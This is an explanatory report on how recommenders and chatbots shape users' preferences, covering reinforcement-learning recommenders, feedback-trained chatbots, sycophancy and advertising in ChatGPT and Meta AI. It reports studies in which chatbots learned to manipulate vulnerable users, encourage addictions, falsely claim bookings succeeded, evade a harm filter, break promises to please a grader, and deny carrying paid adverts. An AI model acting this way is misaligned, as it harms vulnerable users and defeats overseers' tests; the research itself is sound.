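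Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that recommenders that use reinforcement learning follow the last of these methods, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Seeing the first one is worth −100 to him, but it makes him a believer, so each later one is worth 100. The total is positive by the third, so the system converts Bob against his original wishes.

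Letting the final self judge makes this worse, because the system has no incentive to respect any objection it can eventually remove. Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse her future requests for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health because that is easier than continuing to encourage her. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she asked for help. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers creates a similar incentive.

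A system that measures what people want at the beginning and sticks to that can trap them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the company measures his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them and push him back towards them if he has doubts. This approach also doesn't reliably protect people from change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

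We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the earlier or the later Bob is right. If his conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which he dreads at first and later loves, the mathematics could stay the same, but most people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, and conclude that any choice of objective involves a moral judgement about which influences are legitimate.

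Carroll and colleagues also consider a very cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every self the user could become would like the result at least as much as what would have happened without the system. If the user in the ten-step example would otherwise have read ten news stories, the rule forbids the outrage strategy, because the user's first self would prefer the news stories. But it would also forbid the piano lessons. Each of the eight rules they compare either allows influence that users may object to or risks forbidding almost everything useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of how to help friends whose wants change still manage to do it.

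### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think the 2022 penalty is promising but relies on the wrong standard, because comparing a change in preferences with the effect of random recommendations cannot show whether the user welcomes the change. They propose learning users' meta-preferences (their preferences about what they prefer) instead, which also tend to be more stable. A burger restaurant opening nearby may change what someone wants for lunch but probably won't change their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might.

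A service could warn users how an item is likely to affect their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content, and let them decline it. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them. Someone classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could reply that they had watched a few by chance, and the system would then ignore those viewings. Both measures would let users object before recommendations changed their tastes, for example before ten outrage posts changed how they felt about such posts.

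Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could respond by changing the meta-preferences too. It would then have the user's consent, but only because it had changed what they would consent to. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that people often form a preference while expressing it, so asking them what they want can also shape what they want. For example, patients view a treatment more favourably when told how many people survive it than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same.

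Franklin and colleagues question whether a person's real preferences are those they would have after calm reflection with all the facts. They argue that favouring such preferences is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel most themselves when they are emotional. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a recommender should not fill someone's feed with opera because they vaguely wish they liked it.

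### How malleable are real users?

The results of all these simulations depend on how easily users change. If each outrage post raised the chance of a click by 0.01 instead of 0.1, outrage would overtake news after 21 posts instead of three. If the effect wore off overnight, the strategy might never increase total clicks.

Users may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice that a service is changing their opinions and consume less of what it recommends. In the model, opinions change most among users who keep accepting the recommendations. Users who steadily cut down return to their original opinion, but by then they get nothing out of the service. A related paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), cites surveys in which people report choosing content to influence what they are shown later. It also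 draws on a psychological theory that people tend to return to a baseline after a temporary change.

These users are also simulated, but under a different assumption. The experiment on X is a reason for caution about the return to a baseline, because people in it followed new accounts that would continue to influence them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulation results may not hold in the real world, and that findings from real services often conflict on how recommenders affect the variety of what people consume.

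### Long-horizon training in real services

Commercial recommenders do optimise for outcomes beyond the next click. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement-learning system that the Chinese video app Kuaishou had already fully launched. Its objective has no fixed end point and rewards the system for shortening the time before users reopen the app.

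Most of the newer systems plan only to the end of a session. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform, such a system produced 15.81 percent more views of at least ten seconds than one that planned only one step ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also finds a benefit from planning over a session, but estimates it from past records instead of a live test.

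A recommender's incentive to change users depends on the number of steps, so even a single session may be long enough to create it. According to *SWIM* (2026), people spend more than two hours a day on Kuaishou on average. If a typical clip lasts half a minute, that is about 240 recommendations a day, and four were enough in the ten-step example.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest, an app for collecting images, explain that many companies stop short of full reinforcement learning because it needs a lot of data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and is hard to adapt to different parts of an app. Pinterest instead trains its models to predict behaviour later in the same session that tends to precede a return visit, such as saving images after following a chain of related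 ones (a "rabbit hole", as the company calls it). In a live test, this raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 percent.

This simpler method does not remove the incentive. An image that leaves people wanting more of the same tends to be followed by more saves, so the model will learn to rank it higher. Pinterest also uses an automatic search to adjust how much each prediction counts, and chooses settings that improve measures of long-term use. This resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, although Pinterest compares far fewer versions, and much less often.

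Pinterest trains its recommender partly by rewarding it for getting people interested in something new. When a user engages with an image outside their established interests, that example counts double in training. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 percent. Many users would probably welcome this, but Pinterest measured only their behaviour.

The newest work, *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), uses a still longer time horizon. It describes a recommender for a global streaming service that earns a reward for every later event that a language model traces back to a recommendation, possibly days afterwards. The researchers have tested it only on past records. In a separate experiment in the paper, one version of the method extended sessions from about 8 recommendations to the maximum of 30. The longer sessions raised the total reward, even though the average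 reward per recommendation fell slightly, from 0.467 to 0.442.

Companies that report results from live tests usually find only tiny gains in return visits. The system in *SWIM* raised a seven-day measure of return visits by 0.048 percent, and *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a rise of 0.021 percent in weekly retention on Kuaishou. These figures give no sign that recommenders rapidly change users' tastes, but they compare new systems with old ones that were already optimised for engagement, and a week-long test could easily miss a slow change. Watch time and return visits would also rise whether a system had learned people's tastes better or had changed them. Kasirzadeh and Evans' test could in principle distinguish these cases, but a company would first need a reliable model of how its users' preferences change.

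A field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to showing the loop in practice. A platform ran a temporary campaign, intended to promote a social good, for a randomly chosen group of users. The campaign changed what they engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds. Their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The recommender did not plan this, and the users' underlying tastes may not have changed. The brief campaign had a lasting effect because the system treated users' responses to it as evidence of their preferences.

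## A chatbot trained on user approval that singles out vulnerable users

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and a company can use these ratings, as well as users' behaviour, to train the next version of its model. Like a recommender, a chatbot trained this way can score better by influencing the people who supply its reward, and it has more ways to influence them because it writes what they read. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users give gameable feedback, meaning approval that a system can win by misleading or harming them.

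Companies usually pay people to rate replies, but they have good reason to use votes from users, which are free and can help a model adapt to the people it serves. A model generally knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A user who votes, however, is also the person in the conversation, and the chatbot may have notes on them from earlier chats.

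### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, the chatbot replied to a new batch of situations, such as a smoker asking whether it was too late to quit. A second model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups for the chatbot to imitate and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs for it to avoid. They did not use the rest in training.

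The researchers then adjusted the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. They repeated the process with the adjusted chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

The chatbot learned to manipulate users without anyone instructing it to. A language model's replies vary at random, so a few will be slightly more indulgent than the rest. If users rate those replies higher, training makes such replies more common, and the next round of training starts from a more indulgent model.

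### What the chatbot learned

The researchers first assumed that every user gave gameable feedback, and tried four settings.

| Setting | What the user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or violence | Encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A flight, room, table or ticket, when the booking tool always failed | Claim success, ask for more details or cast doubt on the plan |
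| Advice on risky acts | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A view on a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Before training, the model behaved properly almost everywhere, except for some of its advice on risky acts and a strong tendency to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, all of the model's replies to gameable users eventually became harmful. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested how to hide the theft.

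In the booking setting, users did not have to be unusually vulnerable to be misled. They could not see that the booking tool had failed, so anyone might thank the chatbot for a restaurant reservation that had never been made. By the time they found out, their approval would already have counted in training.

### Twenty users in a thousand

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable users, who approved of encouragement, and others, who preferred replies that were supportive but set limits. Notes at the start of each conversation described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

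Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from these notes. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everybody else appropriate advice.

The researchers also tested a version of the chatbot trained with 10 percent gameable users. They gave it two descriptions of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When they described him as relying heavily on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take a small hit. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it warned him about relapsing and offered to help him find other ways to cope.

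An example shows why training on user approval favours singling out vulnerable users. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 20 of them are vulnerable. The vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and caution 4, while the other 980 rate encouragement 2 and caution 8.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from 20 vulnerable users | Rating from 980 others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautions everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
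| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The third approach gets the best average, though only by a tenth of a point. A company that watched average satisfaction would see a slightly better product.

Average test scores can also miss the problem. If the chatbot harms all 20 vulnerable users out of 1,000 and nobody else, the overall rate of harm is 2 percent, which is easy to overlook. Standard tests may miss the harm entirely because they contain no notes about who is asking. A test with 1,000 prompts could include nothing that triggers the harmful behaviour and show a harm rate of zero.

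Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on their trained models. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The second checks whether its comments on a poem or an argument depend on whether the user likes it, and the third measures toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable feedback often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained models scored no differently from the original.

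The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only after a certain trigger. In this case the trigger was a description of a vulnerable person, and no attacker was involved. The company that trained the model could look for the behaviour in conversations like those used in training, but outside testers would not usually have those conversations.

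### Remedies that backfired

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell. But its scores on the public tests improved, so a company relying on those tests might conclude that the fix had worked.

The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

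In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. When a user wanted tickets for an international film festival, it said that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This is arguably worse than the lie, because a user who was lied to will soon find out they have no ticket, while one who was talked out of booking may never suspect the advice. Carroll, in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, compares such filtering to whack-a-mole. Removing one trick leaves the incentive in place, and the chatbot learns another that is harder to detect.

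The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and risky-advice settings, it missed many subtler attempts to steer users, even though the researchers had told it that booking users could not see the tool's errors. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful. Presumably the remaining examples still encouraged harmful behaviour. If mildly indulgent replies pass the filter and users consistently rate them above firm ones, training will keep pushing the model towards indulgence, possibly well beyond anything in the examples.

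Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it occasionally stated a plan to exploit them. The model had not written out its reasoning during training, so training distorted its explanations only indirectly.

### How much depends on the simulation

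This was a small model from 2024. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the effect isn't unique to Llama. All of these models are much weaker than today's leading systems. Those systems may be better at recognising vulnerable people, but they also have more extensive safety training.

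The users were simulated, and some of their behaviour was unrealistic. In the risky-advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot higher afterwards. Williams and colleagues reply that most people's feedback need not resemble the simulation, because a small minority of users whose approval can be won by manipulation is enough for a chatbot to learn it. They also cite an experiment with real people by Wen and co-authors, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince raters that wrong answers were right.

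A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the notes. To check whether the wording mattered, they replaced it with an irrelevant detail, saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. When it had only subtle hints in the messages and no notes, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed it after two.

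In the hardest version, both groups of users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. But half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which makes targeting much easier to learn.

With the ratings in the worked example, encouraging a user raises the chatbot's ratings on average only if the user has more than about a 55 percent chance of being vulnerable. Suppose the chatbot identifies vulnerable users only as well as it did in the hardest version. If half of all users are vulnerable, 79 percent of those it picks out will be vulnerable, so encouraging them will raise its ratings. If only 20 in 1,000 are vulnerable, it will pick out 15 of them and 196 others. Only 7 percent of that group is vulnerable,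 so encouraging them would lower its ratings. The 2 percent result therefore probably depends on clear signs of who is vulnerable. Real chatbots may have such signs, since people tell them about their addictions and loneliness, and some services remember what users said.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

The closest real event affected users in general. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users too much. The updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

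OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and made other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, their votes probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made its replies more sycophantic, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

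OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

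This supports part of the simulation's warning, because users' approval helped a worse model pass its checks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on votes, because OpenAI's account is an early assessment and doesn't compare the update with the same one trained without votes. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed. The flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to spot it within days, and a model that flattered only 20 in every 1,000 users might have stayed in service much longer.

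In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first. It would do less for someone the chatbot had permanently won over, like Alice in the earlier example, who ended up content with the fast food she had asked an assistant to refuse her.

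### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy continued after that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

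The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disagreed with them. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 percent higher. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would reward the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

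This experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disagreeing chatbot making people more contrite. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did include people who made decisions without AI, and its results were more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

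The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think participants learned useful facts from the chatbot and took its flattery into account. With an even more sycophantic version, people's choices converged less but still did not move further apart than without AI.

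These findings are compatible, because a sycophantic adviser can be better than no adviser but worse than a candid one. Users may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about a quarrel with a sister, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and the user badly wants to be right.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for effects over a longer period. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts afterwards than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers had planned the satisfaction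 measure only as an exploratory one.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary one was already sycophantic, so people may like some flattery and dislike a lot of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment.

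Averages like these could hide a vulnerable minority, as they did in the simulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from real users of Claude and looked for conversations that could disempower people in ways they would regret. Such conversations were uncommon, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than usual. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably discourage them. This is some of the best evidence that gameable feedback exists outside simulations, though the researchers note that some people may want to defer to the chatbot.

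Evidence on the most severe cases is harder to interpret. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, about half of them first-hand. The chatbot validated the user's beliefs in 59 cases and challenged them in three. People reported these cases because something had gone wrong, so the reports cannot show how common such harm is.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs from users who had delusions. In these logs, 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3 percent of the users' messages. A statistical model in which chatbot and user influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This suggests that the chatbots did more than echo users, but the study was not an experiment, so it cannot establish that they made anyone's delusions worse.

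### Models that learn to please their grader

The simulated chatbot learned particular ways to win approval, but a more capable model might learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

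This strategy is hard to detect because a model that serves its developer and one that serves its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore made the grader's and developer's preferences conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader who rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but would fail if it kept the promise.

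| Promises broken | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

What the copies had learned about the grader changed the results by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users against company leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed much less during training. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to anyone in authority.

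The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the graders were automated programs, not users. It does not show that o3 flatters people, but it makes good test results harder to trust, because a model that has learned to produce what graders reward may avoid flattery in a sycophancy test and still flatter users elsewhere.

Models from 2026 show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed awareness of a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or rewarded.

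OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk conversations, including those where the danger is clear only from the context. A model that handles context well should be less likely to encourage an addiction that a user mentions. But the comparison covers only high-risk conversations, so a model could improve on it while still flattering people about their quarrels or treating the most dependent users differently.

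## Chatbots that carry adverts or try to keep users talking

Training a chatbot on users' ratings rewards it for pleasing them, even through flattery. Some companies also earn money from their chatbots in ways that have little to do with giving good answers. ChatGPT now carries adverts, so OpenAI gains when a user clicks on one. The makers of companion apps, which offer a virtual friend or partner, gain when people stay longer and come back.

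### How OpenAI chooses an advert

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts may appear on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on more expensive plans or in accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. A labelled advert usually appears below the answer. OpenAI says it keeps adverts away from sensitive topics such as politics and personal health.

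By the end of August, adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this was about a dollar a year per user, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to try to increase it.

OpenAI's system picks adverts by their "expected relevance and outcomes". It uses the current conversation, the advert's text and landing page, and the advertiser's requested audience. If personalisation is on, it can also use the person's past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of them, and the adverts they have clicked on or hidden. When several adverts qualify, the ranking also depends on each advertiser's bid. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the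 auction.

Most advertising campaigns on OpenAI's platform include cost-per-click and outcome-optimised bidding, according to Axios (2026). Advertisers pay for clicks or bid for results such as sales, so OpenAI needs a preference model to predict who will click or buy.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to choose a mattress. Company A will pay $2 for a click and company B will pay $1. From the conversation alone, the system estimates a 1 percent chance that the user will click on A's advert and a 1.5 percent chance for B's. Every 100 showings would then earn an average of $2.00 from A and $1.50 from B, so the system shows A's advert. But ChatGPT has a stored memory that this user has just moved into a tiny flat, and B sells folding mattresses. If that raises the estimate for B to 3 percent, B's advert would earn $3.00 per 100 showings, and the system shows it instead. OpenAI has not published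 its formula, which also weighs relevance, but the example shows how memories can increase advertising revenue. The user may also benefit, since a folding mattress could be what they need.

OpenAI has described its use of memories in different ways. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an August notice under which OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalising adverts. Until they did, it would use only the current topic, their general location and their device type. The help page instead describes personalisation as a setting that users can turn off, and lists past chats and memory among the signals available since February. The difference may depend on the country. OpenAI was expanding advert sales in Europe and elsewhere at the time, and personalised adverts were not initially available in the European Economic Area or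 Switzerland.

OpenAI doesn't show advertisers anyone's chats or memories. It gives them totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Advertisers still benefit from the chats, because OpenAI's system uses the chats to choose who sees each advert.

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an advert talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business (*Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI). MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also change an advert's headline, resize its images or translate its text to make it more relevant. Personal data probably helps more with choosing a product that someone wants than with choosing how to argue for it, since the experiments on political persuasion found only small gains from tailoring arguments.

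### Conversations as data for other adverts

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to select the adverts, posts and short videos they see elsewhere on its services in most regions. Meta (2025) had announced the change that October. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or adverts for boots. Meta compares this to what already happens when somebody likes a page about hiking.

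The comparison is fair for hiking, but people tell chatbots things they would not put on a public page. Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political views to show people adverts. As worded, that promise covers only adverts, but Meta also uses conversations to recommend posts and videos. It may also be hard to avoid inferring sensitive facts from conversations about other topics. Someone who asks for quiet restaurants, loose clothing and a good book on baby names has said nothing about their health, but a shop could guess that they are pregnant.

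Users can block particular advertisers or see fewer adverts on a topic, but the only way to stop Meta from using their AI conversations to target adverts is not to use the AI (MacRumors, 2025). ChatGPT users have more control because they can turn off personalisation, though their current conversation will still determine which adverts they see.

### Adverts inside the answer

A company could also put the advert inside the answer, where it would look like advice. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that does this in *GenAI Advertising*. For each new subject, a language model picked the closest of 576 topics and chose a random product from a list for that topic, to imitate an auction. The model also used the person's messages to build a profile of their age, interests and personality. The researchers instructed the chatbot to work the product subtly into its reply.

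The researchers recruited 179 people and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants did tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, then rated the chatbot. Some used GPT-4o and others the older GPT-3.5. With each model, one group saw no adverts, another saw unlabelled adverts, and a third saw the same kind of adverts with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

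Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the advert groups noticed products or brands, but many did not realise that these were adverts. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Only 51.7 percent of those shown the label noticed it, and two people clicked on it, according to Tang, Sun and colleagues' slides for *Ads That Talk Back*.

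Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts as more helpful, credible and relevant than any other version, including GPT-4o without adverts. They seem to have taken the links and brand names for sources. People who saw the unlabelled adverts also responded to the products 19.1 percent more positively than people in any other group. GPT-4o's ratings fell when the adverts were labelled. A company that tuned its chatbot to users' ratings could therefore find that leaving the adverts unlabelled improved its results.

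The adverts made the answers slightly worse by other measures. Scores fell by about 2.5 percentage points on two of six standard tests, covering general knowledge and programming, and changed by less than one point on the other four. A language model used as a judge also rated the ordinary chatbot's answers better in every category of a conversation test. In one cover letter, the chatbot praised the design service Canva in the applicant's voice, which the applicant had not asked for and thought inappropriate.

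When participants suspected something, they usually asked the chatbot about it instead of clicking the label. One asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Others told it to remove the product, which GPT-4o did more reliably than GPT-3.5. After learning about the adverts, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

Hiding adverts in a chatbot's answers fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation better than most of the cases so far. The operator intends the influence, hides it, and relies on people believing that the assistant is answering on their behalf. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin (2026), warn in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

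The experiment is less useful for estimating how much such adverts would sell, because each group had only about 30 people and the researchers recorded attitudes, not purchases. Some participants said they would follow the chatbot's advice, and Tang and Shin's article, reprinted in Fast Company Middle East, describes some who said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to it. But people in the groups without adverts also planned to follow its advice, so most of this influence may come from the chatbot's usefulness.

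The experiment also does not show that the personal profiles made any difference, because everyone who saw adverts saw personalised ones. Random adverts on the same topic might have worked just as well. The chatbot advertised whenever a product was even slightly relevant, which gave people far more chances to notice the adverts than they would have if a company showed them once a week.

### Can anyone check that answers stay independent?

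OpenAI says that its adverts do not affect ChatGPT's answers. The advertising runs on separate systems, and by default the chatbot cannot see the adverts below its replies. This design avoids the main problem in Tang and colleagues' experiment, because users don't have to work out which sentence in the answer somebody paid for.

In its post announcing the test, OpenAI also said that adverts help to fund better free and low-cost plans. This is a real benefit, because chatbots are expensive to run and most people in the world cannot afford a subscription to the best one. A student who uses the free plan to learn chemistry may gladly accept an occasional advert for a laptop in return.

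People on the free plan can also turn off adverts if they accept fewer messages and no access to tools such as image generation. If most of them keep the adverts, OpenAI could reasonably say that they prefer this arrangement, but users have to find the option in the settings, and Beshears and colleagues list passive choice among the conditions that can make people's choices differ from their interests. Asking new users to choose between the two versions, with neither preselected, would give better evidence of what they want.

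Outsiders could test part of the claim that answers stay independent. They could create similar free accounts, randomly choose half to go without adverts, and ask the same shopping questions from all of them. If adverts affected answers, those given to the accounts with adverts might mention advertisers more often. Detecting a small effect would take many answers. If 10 percent of answers about mattresses normally mentioned a certain brand, the testers would need about 3,800 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent.

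Even a perfect result would not rule out that the model favours advertisers for everyone in both groups. To check for this, the testers could record how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after that company starts advertising, and compare the change with that for rival companies that never advertise.

A harder problem is that the chatbot could become better at turning users into customers without ever favouring a particular advertiser. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two versions of its model. One settles the mattress question in a single reply, while the other offers a useful list of things to compare and leaves the user wanting to look at some mattresses. The second might earn more from adverts, even though both answer honestly and neither can see the adverts. If advertising revenue influenced which version OpenAI released, the effect would resemble that in Krueger and colleagues'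 simulations, where selection favoured programs that changed their users even though no program was rewarded for doing so.

OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust and experience above revenue. There is no public evidence here that it does otherwise. But an outsider who can only question ChatGPT cannot find out why OpenAI chose one version of the model over another. An independent auditor would need to see which measurements OpenAI used in its release decisions and whether any depended on advertising.

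Advertisers increasingly want to know whether adverts lead to sales, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools to measure this. The tools don't require any change to the chatbot's answers, but they make it easier for everyone involved to see how much such a change would be worth.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Even when a company keeps adverts out of the answers, it may want longer conversations because they give it more information and more chances to show adverts. Roytburg (2025) reports in Fortune that an expert predicted Meta's use of chats for advertising would lead to bots designed to keep people talking. Many companion apps already have a similar incentive, because they sell subscriptions, extra features or adverts.

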